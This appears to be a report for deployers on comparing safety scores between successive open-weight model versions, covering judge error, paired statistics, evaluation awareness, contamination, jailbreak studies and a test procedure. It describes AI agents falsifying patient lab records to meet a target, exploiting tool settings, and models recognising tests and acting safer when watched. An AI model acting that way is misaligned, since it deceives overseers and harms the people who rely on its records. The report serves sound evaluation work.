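Chouldechova and colleagues show how two equally safe systems can get different scores. Attacks succeed half the time on both, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each, yet the reported rates are 46% for one system and 60% for the other. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of harmful answers from the first system and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. Its errors therefore lower the first system's reported rate and raise the second's.

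The same thing could happen between two versions of one model. If the newer version refuses by offering a safer alternative, a judge that looks for "I can't help with that" will count more of its refusals as compliance than of its predecessor's. Using the same judge for both versions is therefore necessary but not enough. A careful evaluator also has people label a sample of answers from each version and reports the judge's error rates for each.

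Adding more judges is of limited help, because judges can agree and still be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which its judges were almost unanimous and usually wrong. Jia and colleagues treat agreement as a sign of reliability in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, where the four judges mostly agreed with one another on more than 85% of tasks. For agents, a better check than another judge is a program that records whether the agent used a forbidden tool, because it doesn't have to interpret any text. Jia and colleagues ran one, and its results matched their judges' on 81% to 85% of tasks.

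### Could the gain be luck?

In an invented example, a tester gives the same 300 harmful prompts, once each, to a model and its successor. The older model refuses 246 (82%) and the successor refuses 261 (87%), a gain of five percentage points.

The simplest method treats the two results as separate samples. The variance of a share is p(1 − p)/n, so the calculation goes:

- Predecessor: 0.82 × 0.18 / 300 = 0.000492
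- Successor: 0.87 × 0.13 / 300 = 0.000377
- Standard error of the difference: √(0.000492 + 0.000377) = 0.0295, or 2.95 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 5.8 points, either side of the result, from about −0.8 to 10.8. It includes zero, so on this calculation the successor might be no safer than the predecessor.

But both versions answered the same prompts, and this method throws that information away. Some prompts are easy to refuse and some are hard, whichever version gets them. Matching the results prompt by prompt gives this table:

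| | Successor refuses | Successor complies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor refuses | 237 | 9 | 246 |
| Predecessor complies | 24 | 30 | 54 |
| Total | 261 | 39 | 300 |

The versions behaved alike on 267 prompts. The successor gained 24 refusals and lost 9. With b for the losses, c for the gains and n for the number of prompts, *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) gives the standard error as:

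√((b + c) − (c − b)²/n) / n = √(33 − 0.75) / 300 = 0.0189

Multiplying by 1.96 gives 3.7 points, so the interval runs from about 1.3 to 8.7 and no longer includes zero.

The exact McNemar test is another way to check this result. If the versions were equally safe, each of the 33 changed prompts would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 9, in either direction, would then be about 0.014, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The free Python library *evalci* (2026) runs this test and several alternatives.

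A reader who has only the two totals can't do the paired calculation, which is the main reason to ask a tester for the individual verdicts. If the successor had gained 40 refusals and lost 25, the totals would still be 246 and 261, but the paired interval would run from −0.2 to 10.2 percentage points.

The prompts on which the judge's verdict changed are also the best place to look for judge errors. A judge that gets 5% of answers wrong makes about 30 mistakes in 600 answers, nearly as many as the 33 changes. One person can read those 33 pairs of answers in an afternoon. A random sample of the other pairs is also worth reading, since the judge may have missed a change.

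Asking each prompt several times and averaging the results lets a comparison detect smaller differences. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates the effect for HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions. If two models each get about half the answers right, an unpaired comparison can detect a difference of 11 points. Pairing the results by question lowers that to 8 points, and averaging as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang found that random variation in a model's answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions does. This evidence comes mostly from capability tests, so testers should check whether the same holds for refusals.

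Repeating prompts does not make up for having too few of them. *New Report*, from NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all the similar questions it might face. Two models can differ clearly in accuracy on the fixed set but not on the wider one. Deployers nearly always care about the wider set, because their users will not send the 300 prompts in the test. The prompts also need to be reasonably distinct, because thirty requests, each reworded ten times, provide much less information than 300 separate ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, offers a correction for related questions.

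### How weights pick the winner

Publishers often combine several measures into one composite score. A simple composite is S = wR + (1 − w)C, where R is the refusal rate on harmful requests, C is the share of harmless requests that the model answers, and w is the weight on refusals. Take two invented models:

| | R | C | S at w = 0.5 | S at w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.775 | 0.88 |
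| Model B | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.875 | 0.86 |

Model B scores higher with equal weights, Model A scores higher when refusals count for 80% of the total, and the two tie at 75%. The ranking therefore depends on the choice of weights. Artificial Analysis's index, for example, puts more weight on refusals.

A deployer can set its own weight from two estimates. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and answering it is 100 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. The weight on refusals is then 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.999), or about 0.09, and Model B is much better. If one request in 100 is harmful and answering it is 1,000 times as bad, the weight is about 0.91 and Model A is better. The estimates will be rough, but they make the deployer's assumptions explicit.

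Real rankings can be just as sensitive to how measures are weighted. Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) weights five measures equally, which puts Kimi K2.6 ahead of Nemotron 3 Ultra by 93.77 to 93.55. Nemotron scores slightly higher on protecting confidential data, and counting that measure three times would put it first.

### Models that recognise the test

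Evaluation awareness can distort a comparison between two versions of a model if the newer version recognises tests more often. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares OLMo-3-32B-Think with OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, which had the same training plus about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. The newer version mentioned the possibility of a test in its reasoning roughly twice as often. The post also cites work by Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, which found that newer open-weight models mention tests more often and that this inflates their measured safety.

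Rates of evaluation awareness also vary widely between rival models. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports results from Neo Research, a Singapore lab that put models in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. Kimi K2.6 scored 60% and GLM 5.1 scored 39%.

Researchers disagree about how much thinking about being tested changes what models do. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing such thoughts changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which it had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. It also cites a finding that models often behave more safely when they mention tests. That correlation by itself is weak evidence that suspicion causes the safer behavior, because a crude, obviously staged request could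 make a model both suspicious and more likely to refuse.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect more directly by giving 35 open-weight models the same 200 harmful requests with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when they were told that a grader would assess the answer, and to 12.2% when they were told that the situation was real.

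The paper concludes that test scores make models look safer than they are in use. Its averages don't clearly support this, since the models were at least as careful when told that the situation was real. They do show that a sentence of framing can move a safety score by five or six points, as much as the gain in the invented example above. The choice of judge mattered here too, as a language model found 21 significant framing effects out of 140, while a keyword search found one.

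The kind of evaluation awareness also matters. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it reasoned that a user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it reasoned that the user was testing its limits. A single awareness rate would combine the two, even though the first makes the model look less safe and the second makes it look safer.

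*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested. Concordia AI published its results for DeepSeek V4 Pro but urged caution about two benchmarks, Agentic-Misalignment and Shutdown-Resistance.

An evaluator comparing two versions should report how often each one mentions being tested. If the rates are similar, the difference between the versions may still be meaningful when neither score predicts real behaviour. If the successor's rate is much higher, the evaluator can write pairs of prompts that make the same request, one worded like a benchmark and one like an ordinary user, and check whether the successor improves on both. Counting mentions is not enough, because models can recognise a test without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation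 Awareness* describes a model trained to do this so that researchers can study the behaviour.

Size and training may both contribute to a model's awareness that it is being tested. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, examined the internal activity of 15 models and found that this awareness rose with size. Nayan and colleagues asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones and found that size mattered less than training to follow instructions. A deployer should therefore expect more of this awareness when a successor is larger or has had more training.

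### Leaked questions and tests that are too easy

Public test questions can end up in a model's training data, a problem called contamination. The model may then refuse those exact questions but answer similar ones. As Ubicloud notes, a high score can't show whether a model is reliably safe or has seen the test before.

The evidence that developers train on benchmarks is stronger for capability than for safety. GLM-5.2, for example, fell short of Z.ai's claims on PortBench, which CAISI describes as uncontaminated. Developers could also train on refusal benchmarks, many of which have been public for years, but direct proof that they do is hard to find.

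The usual remedy is to keep test questions private. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Researchers and other experts can contribute their own data, and NIST will run leading models on it and send back a comparison. This could suit, for example, a group of hospitals that wants a medical safety test but has nobody to run one.

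A deployer can also check for leaks on a small scale by writing new prompts that resemble the public ones. If the successor beats its predecessor on the public prompts but not on the new ones, the gain is suspect. Comparing the predecessor's scores on the two sets helps show whether the new prompts are harder. Because the weights are open, the deployer can run the test on its own machines and never show the questions to the developer.

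Other tests have become too easy to separate good models. Suppose the predecessor fails on three of 300 prompts and the successor fails on none. The exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.25, so even a perfect score isn't enough to show that the successor is better. The predecessor would have to fail on at least six prompts for a perfect score to be a significant improvement at the 5% level.

Ubicloud's study, which the company commissioned from Superagent.sh, shows how much an easy test can hide. Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.6 both scored 100 for resistance to jailbreaks on standard benchmarks, and Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 99.5. Superagent.sh then had an AI agent look for weaknesses in each model and change its approach when an attempt failed:

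| Model | Standard benchmarks | Confirmed failures under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.95 | 6 of 60 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 93.77 | 27 of 64 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 93.55 | 31 of 63 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.90 | 40 of 63 |

The totals are large enough to show a difference in failure rates between Claude and Kimi, but not to show whether Kimi or Nemotron is safer. Assuming the attempts are independent, the 95% interval for the gap between Claude and Kimi is about 18 to 46 points, while the interval for Kimi and Nemotron is −10 to 24. Scores for single risks are less reliable, because each comes from about 12 attempts and one more failure changes it by about eight points. The comparison is also uneven, since the agent chose different attacks for each model and Claude had its maker's guardrails.

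### English prompts and hidden reasoning

Most of the studies above used English prompts, which Wan and colleagues list as a limitation of their own work. Language can affect the judge's scoring as well as the model's answers. A classifier that recognises English refusals may miss Polish ones, and the same answer can be harmless in one country and inflammatory in another.

Language can also affect whether a model finishes its answer. In a question-answering test, *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* found that models hit the limit on reasoning length most often in languages with little training data, such as Amharic. If a refusal test counted those cut-off answers as refusals, the model would look safest in the language it handled worst. A firm that serves Amharic speakers should have a fluent speaker write the prompts and check a sample of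 the verdicts, and should report results for each language separately.

Reading a model's reasoning as well as its answer can also change the result. In Ubicloud's study, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 62.2 for data protection on standard benchmarks. When the testers read the reasoning too, 11 of 12 adaptive attempts exposed protected information. The attacks also differed, so reading the reasoning doesn't account for all of the drop.

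The best practice is to grade the answer and the reasoning separately and publish both results. A combined score would be unfair to a model whose reasoning nobody will see.

### Good averages with one bad category

The 47.1% average in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* covers 16 kinds of failure, so a council planning to use agents for permits would learn little from it. When Jia and colleagues tested whether agents would act on misleading information, such as a summary that contradicted the official records, the unsafe share was 77.9%. In one of their scenarios, an agent closed a building permit while a fire-safety inspection was still outstanding.

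Differences within a single category are harder to detect because the samples are smaller. If the 300 prompts in the invented example covered ten categories equally, each would have 30. Even a paired interval would then extend about 12 points either side of the measured difference, so a category could get noticeably worse without the test detecting it.

Checking many categories also makes false alarms more likely. With 16 independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 56%. Statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence when they make more comparisons. When Wan and colleagues applied such a correction, the HarmBench classifier's result that Llama-2 was more vulnerable was no longer significant, but the opposite result from OpenAI Moderation remained significant.

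A deployer can avoid most of this trouble by choosing the two or three categories that matter to its product before it sees any results, and testing each with at least a few hundred prompts. If another category looks worse, the deployer can write new prompts for it and test both versions again. A real regression should show up in the second test, while a false alarm usually won't.

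## Using the record of past version changes

Deployers often have to form a first opinion of a new version before anyone outside the developer has tested it. Their best guide then is how earlier upgrades turned out. Several studies have run the same tests on successive versions of the same models, though they measure different kinds of safety and often cover closed model families as well as open-weight ones.

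### Agents under pressure to hit a target

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) introduces ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break rules to meet a performance target. In each of its 40 scenarios, a model works with files and command-line tools in a sandbox. Nobody asks the model to do anything wrong, but cheating is the easy way to reach the target. In one scenario, a clinical trial needs 50 eligible patients and the database has only 30. MiniMax-M2.7 rewrote the lab results of 25 ineligible patients so that they qualified.

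Each scenario has two wordings, one with an order to reach the target and one that only makes the target attractive, which gives up to 80 runs per model. Four AI judges scored each run from 0 to 5, and a run counted as misconduct if its median score was 3 or more. Li and colleagues compared nine models with their predecessors. The last column gives the change in percentage points, with a 95% interval calculated by pairing the results by scenario.

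| Family | Weights | Versions | Misconduct | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | Closed | 4.1 → 4.20 | 40.0% → 62.8% | +22.8 (11.3 to 34.8) |
| GPT | Closed | 5.1 → 5.5 | 6.3% → 21.2% | +14.9 (4.9 to 26.2) |
| Qwen, small | Open | 3-30B → 3.6-27B | 39.2% → 43.8% | +4.5 (−11.8 to 21.2) |
| Kimi K2 | Open | 0905 → 2.6 | 32.5% → 33.8% | +1.2 (−11.2 to 15.0) |
| Claude Opus | Closed | 4.5 → 4.7 | 1.3% → 0.0% | −1.3 (−3.9 to 0.0) |
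| GLM | Open | 4.6 → 5.1 | 30.4% → 25.0% | −5.4 (−20.0 to 9.3) |
| MiniMax M | Open | 2 → 2.7 | 42.5% → 35.9% | −6.6 (−15.0 to 1.8) |
| Qwen, large | Closed | 3-Max → 3.6-Max-Preview | 35.4% → 28.8% | −6.7 (−22.3 to 9.6) |
| Gemini Pro | Closed | 3.0 → 3.1 | 55.6% → 43.8% | −11.8 (−26.0 to 2.3) |

Misconduct fell in five model families and rose in four, but only the rises for Grok and GPT are too large to be explained by chance. Chance alone would produce a roughly even split between rises and falls in the other seven, so deployers can't use this count to estimate how often upgrades make agents worse.

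None of the four open-weight pairs shows a clear change in how often the model misbehaved, but the average severity score fell clearly for GLM (from 1.96 to 0.92) and MiniMax (from 1.68 to 1.37), so those upgrades probably made misconduct less serious. Li and colleagues left DeepSeek's models out of the study because of an institutional policy.

### Two generations of multimodal models

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, tested whether models answer harmful requests. They had 26 professional red teamers (people who attack models to find weaknesses) write 726 prompts about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. Half were text only and half combined text with an image. They gave the prompts to four models and later to those models' successors, and human raters scored every answer for harm. The table gives attack success rates.

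| Versions | All prompts | With images | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 19% → 27% | 9% → 27% | 30% → 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 9% → 19% | 5% → 19% | 12% → 20% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 62% → 55% | 61% → 50% | 63% → 60% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 39% → 34% | 47% → 35% | 31% → 33% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives different figures for some of the older models, but only the appendix figures are consistent with the changes the paper reports.

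Attacks succeeded more often on the newer GPT and Claude models, which are closed, and less often on the newer Pixtral and Qwen models. Neither improvement is strong evidence that newer open-weight models resist attacks better. Mistral's Pixtral models are open-weight, but Pixtral Large is far bigger than Pixtral 12B, so size may explain the improvement. Alibaba offered Qwen VL Plus only as a service, so the Qwen comparison is not between two sets of downloadable weights.

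The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright less often than their predecessors. A refusal counts as harmless on the raters' scale, so a model that answers more requests has more chances to give a harmful answer. The panel of raters changed between the two rounds, and a stricter second panel could account for some of the rise for GPT and Claude. If so, Pixtral and Qwen improved by more than the table shows.

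*aiXamine* (2026) found large improvements across similar GPT and Claude upgrades. On its 0-to-100 scale of jailbreak resistance, scores rose from 51 for GPT-4o to 90 for GPT-5, and from 71 for Claude 3.5 to 98 for Claude 4.5. *aiXamine* used three established types of jailbreak, which developers can train against, whereas Ford and colleagues used new prompts written by people. That may explain why the two studies disagree, though nobody has tested it.

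The open-weight Qwen3.5 models scored about 99 on the same scale, higher than any closed model. Yet the slightly newer Qwen3.6-27B misbehaved in 43.8% of runs in the tests by Li and colleagues. A model that is good at refusing jailbreaks can evidently still falsify records to meet a target.

### Four generations of Gemma

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) followed one open-weight family, Google's Gemma, for longer. A program developed new jailbreaks against each generation, keeping and varying the ones that worked best. Mitra also gave each model the same 400 harmful prompts without any jailbreak.

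| Attack success | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New jailbreaks, all topics | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| New jailbreaks, cybercrime | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
| New jailbreaks, misinformation | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |
| Plain prompts | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |

A firm that moved from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 probably got a less safe model, then a safer one if it moved on to Gemma 4. Mitra ran the jailbreak search only three times per model, too few to establish statistical significance. An earlier version of the paper reported significance because of a programming error.

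The results on the plain prompts strengthen the case. A simple unpaired calculation puts the rise from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 at between 2 and 10 percentage points. This assumes the AI judge was equally accurate on both models, which is uncertain. When a larger judge checked 46 of the answers the first had called harmful, it confirmed only 34.

Mitra found the rise mainly in cybercrime and misinformation, so the safety gains Google claimed in Gemma 3's model card could still be real in other areas. But a deployer who read only the card would have expected the model to be safer in every area.

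Jailbreaks developed against other generations succeeded on Gemma 3 about 5% to 7% of the time, compared with 33.7% for new ones. A deployer that tested Gemma 3 only with attacks that had worked on Gemma 2 would have missed most of its weaknesses.

### Later models and the robotic health attendant

The broadest evidence of improvement comes from *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026). Nakao and Takemoto gave 72 models, 46 of them open-weight, control of a simulated robot in a patient's room. They gave each model 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or to give one patient another's medication. An AI judge recorded a violation when a response broke a principle of medical ethics.

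Later models tended to commit fewer violations. The correlation between release date and violation rate was −0.46 among open-weight models and −0.40 among closed ones, on a scale where −1 would mean that every later model did better than every earlier one. The correlation among open-weight models remained after Nakao and Takemoto accounted for model size. Violation rates had no clear relation to over-refusal across the 72 models, so the safer models were not simply refusing everything. Within the Claude and Gemini families, though, versions with fewer violations tended to refuse more harmless instructions.

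Even so, the open-weight models had a median violation rate of 72.8%, compared with 23.7% for closed models. The trend was weaker or uneven within some families, including Qwen. The study included no GLM, Kimi or MiniMax models and only one DeepSeek model, so it can't show whether upgrades within those families improved safety.

### Whether newer models write safer code

Firms that use coding assistants also face the risk that the model writes insecure code for a well-meaning user. Two studies measured this with CWEval, a set of 119 programming tasks that each involve a known type of security flaw. CWEval runs every program twice, once to see whether it works and once with an input designed to exploit the flaw.

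Both studies focus on the difference between two success rates:

security gap = rate of working code − rate of code that works and is secure

*Smarter, but Not Safer* (Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues) tested four versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama, with ten attempts per task. From the first version to the last, the gap narrowed by about 22 points for GPT and 13 for Claude, but did not change significantly for Llama, the only open-weight family. The paper calls the closed models' gains marginal, at around 5 points, but that is roughly the gain from the first upgrade alone.

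Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues challenged the conclusion that models get smarter but not safer in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (October 2026). They tested 32 models from seven families, including three successive versions of each family's main model, with 100 attempts per task. Five of the families are open-weight: Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax. In all seven families, the newest version wrote more working, secure code than the first. Every open-weight family also narrowed its gap significantly on at least one of the study's two main measures.

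Part of the disagreement is about what "safer" means. The share of programs that worked rose from 69% with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to 94% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the share that was also secure rose by about as much. A firm that upgraded got more secure code, but the share of programs that worked and had an exploitable flaw barely changed, at about 28% with the new model. Those programs are arguably the most dangerous kind, because they pass ordinary tests and go into products.

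The rest is mostly about which models represent open-weight models as a whole. Santos de Moura and colleagues argue that Llama alone can't, and their five model families are better evidence on that question. Some of the improvement may come from CWEval appearing in the training data, since the benchmark is older than most of the models.

Progress was not steady in this study either. With 50 attempts per task, the gap widened at the middle version by about 7 points for Qwen and 4 each for GLM and Kimi, then narrowed at the newest. With a single attempt, none of the three changed significantly at the middle version. DeepSeek improved overall, but its two newest models produced insecure code in nearly every working answer to tasks about loading untrusted data. CWEval has only one or two tasks for several types of flaw, so results for a single type are tentative.

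### Whether gains carry over to African languages

In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on harmful prompts in English and seven African languages, some translated and some written for African settings. They separated refusals from deflections, which are off-topic answers that usually mean the model didn't understand. The distinction matters when comparing versions because a model that understands a language better may also give more harmful answers in it. For example, between Grok-3 and Grok-4.3, deflections on one set of Amharic prompts fell sharply while attack success rose from 13% to 18%.

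| Attack success | English | African languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5.2 (closed) | 16.5% → 5.8% | 23.5% → 9.3% |
| Grok-3 → Grok-4.3 (closed) | 32.8% → 17.9% | 31.5% → 11.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B → Gemma 4 31B (open) | 26.1% → 15.4% | 15.6% → 16.6% |

Akinode and colleagues conclude that gains between model generations transfer well to African languages. That holds overall for GPT and Grok. But Gemma, the only open-weight family with two generations in the results, improved only in English. In the African languages, Gemma 4 refused less often than Gemma 3 (68.8% against 75.5%) and deflected more often.

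The one-point rise in Gemma's attack success rate is too small to mean anything, especially since the AI judge agreed with human raters only 65% of the time in these languages. But there is no sign of the large improvement seen in English. A firm serving Hausa speakers can't assume that an English safety gain applies to its users.

### How a falling trend allows frequent regressions

Violations can fall overall even when many individual upgrades increase them, because models vary widely around the trend. The robot study is detailed enough for a rough estimate of how often an upgrade increases violations.

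Among the open-weight models in the study, those released one standard deviation later had violation rates 13 percentage points lower on average at the same size. One standard deviation is probably seven or eight months, since the release dates span a little over two years. Individual models typically differed from the trend by about 15 points (the square root of the remaining variance, 0.022). The difference between two models therefore typically departs from what the trend predicts by about 21 points (15 × √2).

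If the variation follows a normal distribution, the chance that the newer of two models is worse depends on the time between them:

| Time between releases | Average improvement | Chance that the newer model is worse |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5 points | 40% |
| 6 months | 10 points | 31% |
| 12 months | 21 points | 16% |

The calculation treats two versions from one developer as if they were as different as any two models. Nakao and Takemoto found no sign that models in a family were more alike after accounting for size and date, but they had only four families to compare. If successive versions do resemble each other, regressions are less common than the table suggests.

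Average violation rates can also fall because the mix of model families changes. The robot study's 17 Llama models, mostly older, had an average violation rate of 80.7%. Adding newer models from safer families would lower the average for recent releases, even if no family had improved from one version to the next.

### Possible causes of regressions

Some researchers suspect that training for capability makes models less safe. Li and colleagues suggest this for the small Qwen model, but they call it an untested hypothesis, and the rise in Qwen's misbehavior was small enough to be chance. Their comparison of model sizes gave mixed results. The larger gpt-oss model misbehaved in ten runs where the smaller one had behaved, partly because it read the tools' source code and found settings to exploit, and it improved on the smaller model in four. In the Qwen family, the larger model did better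 than the smaller one in 13 runs and worse in one.

The code studies have more direct evidence that capability can bring new flaws. Santos de Moura and colleagues read the insecure programs and found that the newest main models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek had replaced a plain text search with a more powerful pattern search, which an attacker can use to tie up a server. The flaw is well documented, but it is not known why training led the models to prefer this approach.

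Another explanation is that safety training covers too narrow a range of situations. Li and colleagues argue that teaching a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't prepare it for an ordinary task with a tempting shortcut. When they asked GLM-5.1 to judge its own work afterwards, it called 19 of its 20 misbehaving runs unethical, so it could recognise the problem. Narrow training could also explain why almost no cybercrime attacks on Gemma 4 succeeded but many misinformation attacks did. This is still conjecture, because none of these studies trained the same model with and without broader safety data.

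New modalities are the weakest explanation. Gemma 3 was the first Gemma to accept images, and Mitra suggests that this change disrupted its safety training. But Gemma 4 also accepts images and was the safest of the four, and Mitra acknowledges that changes in training data or methods could explain the results equally well. GPT-5's higher attack success with images doesn't support this explanation, since GPT-4o already accepted them. Ford and colleagues had only API access and say they can't attribute any of the changes they measured to a cause.

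### What to expect from the next version

For openly harmful requests in English, the odds are perhaps two to one that a successor released about six months later will be safer. DeepSeek V4 Pro's improvement between April and August is consistent with this. The difference between three-month and one-year gaps suggests that the odds are better for a firm that skips a version or two.

The record gives less reason for optimism about agents. In ODCV-Bench, the rate of misbehavior didn't clearly change between versions in any of the four open-weight pairs, and both clear changes among closed models were increases. The security of generated code improved over two upgrades in all five open-weight families, but a single upgrade can still make it worse. For image prompts and less common languages, there are too few open-weight pairs to predict a change in either direction.

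A deployer that cares about several kinds of safety can expect at least one to get worse in a new version. If each of three measures has an independent one-in-three chance of worsening, the chance that at least one does is about 70%. A single regression in an otherwise good report is therefore normal, and how much it matters depends on the product. A report that compares two versions on many measures and finds no regressions is more surprising, and its tests may have been too small or too easy to detect one.

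## Testing both versions in your own setting and deciding

Past upgrades can give a deployer reason to expect a regression somewhere, but the deployer has to run both versions in its own product to find out whether one occurs there.

Official guidance covers only part of this work. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft from January 2026, is partly for deployers but covers only benchmarks that a program runs and grades. *Best Practice* (2026) builds on that draft. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, and leaves out refusal, agent and propensity tests, which are the most relevant to an upgrade.

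The closest thing to a full procedure is the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a draft from IMDA, Singapore's digital regulator. It covers testing the whole application, including prompts and filters, instead of the model alone. But it was written for text tasks such as answering questions and leaves agents to a later version, so deployers have to design their own tests of tool use. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a NIST draft, offers a general four-stage method for designing them.

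### Listing the harms and setting tolerances

An online furniture shop, invented for this example, runs its customer-service agent on an open-weight model. The agent answers questions, looks up orders and issues refunds. A new version of the model has come out, and the shop wants to know whether to switch.

The shop first lists what could go wrong. The agent could help a stranger with a harmful request, grant a refund that the shop's policy forbids, reveal another customer's data, or refuse harmless questions. The shop then sets a tolerance for each failure, the highest rate it will accept.

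Turning the percentage into a count makes it easier to choose a tolerance. Suppose 20 customers a day ask for refunds that the policy forbids. If the agent grants 1% of them, the shop pays one such refund every five days, which it can afford. The same percentage can be far too high elsewhere. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-support system at the software company Verint that handles 5.3 million chats a month. A 1% fault rate there would spoil 53,000 chats a month.

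For the worst harms, such as terrorist content and self-harm, IMDA recommends a "hard gate", where one test failure is enough to block the release. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, combines hard gates with a looser general limit. By default, it requires 95% of an application's answers to be safe, but even one piece of harmful specialist advice calls for investigation and a fix.

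IMDA also expects a new version to be at least as safe as the old one. Deployers need this rule as well as fixed limits, because a new version can get noticeably less safe without exceeding a limit. They also need the limits, because a version that only has to match the old one can keep all its faults.

The deployer should write down the limits before seeing any results, because it is tempting to relax a limit that a promising model has just missed. CAISI took a similar precaution with DeepSeek V4 Pro by committing to its benchmarks in advance. IMDA allows later changes if the deployer documents the evidence for them, such as a new safeguard that makes a failure less harmful.

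### Fixing both configurations

The deployer records each version's checkpoint, precision, system prompt, chat template, temperature, reasoning effort, tools and filters, and keeps them unchanged for the whole test. Reproducing a published refusal score first helps confirm that the set-up works.

The system prompt is the hardest of these to settle. Using the deployer's existing prompt for both versions may favor the old one, because the prompt was written for it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that the grading must always be the same, but that whether prompts and settings need to be identical depends on the purpose of the test. A deployer is choosing between two products it could run, so it should test each version with the prompt it would use in deployment.

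The old prompt is a good starting point. When Casey and colleagues replaced Claude 3 Haiku in Verint's system, they found that the existing prompt worked surprisingly well with other models, and that neither rewriting it by hand nor using automatic tools produced a clearly better one. If the new version needs a different prompt, the deployer should develop it on examples that are not in the test.

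Formatting errors can look like more serious failures. Verint's system needs answers in XML, a structured text format, and Casey and colleagues dropped both gpt-oss models because the models couldn't produce it consistently. Qwen3-32B had a similar problem until the team added examples to the prompt. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) examined an upgrade in which a model's instruction-following score fell by 3.9 points under strict grading but by only 0.04 points under grading that allowed for differences in format. Deployers should count formatting errors separately from safety failures.

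The model may also do more jobs than the deployer remembers. *AI Assurance* (2026) points out that one customer question can involve several model calls, including one to check safety, one to rewrite the question and one to answer it. If the new version will handle all of these calls, each needs its own test.

### Building the test set

Ordinary prompts should come from the deployer's own logs, with personal details removed. A random sample shows how the agent treats typical customers, but it will contain few attacks, so somebody has to write those.

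Public prompts can save some of this work. Testers of CheckMate, a WhatsApp service that checks suspected scams, started with sets that included 300 prompts from one public benchmark and 100 from another, then wrote 386 of their own. According to IMDA, tests specific to the service were essential for finding weaknesses that came from how people use it.

A random sample may also contain too few prompts in a minority language. If a tenth of the shop's customers write in Polish, a sample of 300 would include only about 30 Polish prompts, so the shop should add more.

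Each harmful request should be paired with a similar harmless one, to show whether the model can tell them apart or refuses both. Artificial Analysis does this in its index by testing harmful and harmless requests about the same type of harm. For the shop, a request for the refund on a stranger's order could be paired with a request to return a gift that a relative ordered.

To test tool use, the shop connects the agent to copies of its order and payment systems, filled with invented customers. A program then checks whether the agent issued a refund, without relying on the agent's reply.

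### How many tests are enough

Suppose a version fails none of its n tests. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible, at 95% confidence:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 300 tests, the upper bound is about 1%, using the approximation 3/n, known as the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists use this rule to estimate an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that nobody in a trial had.

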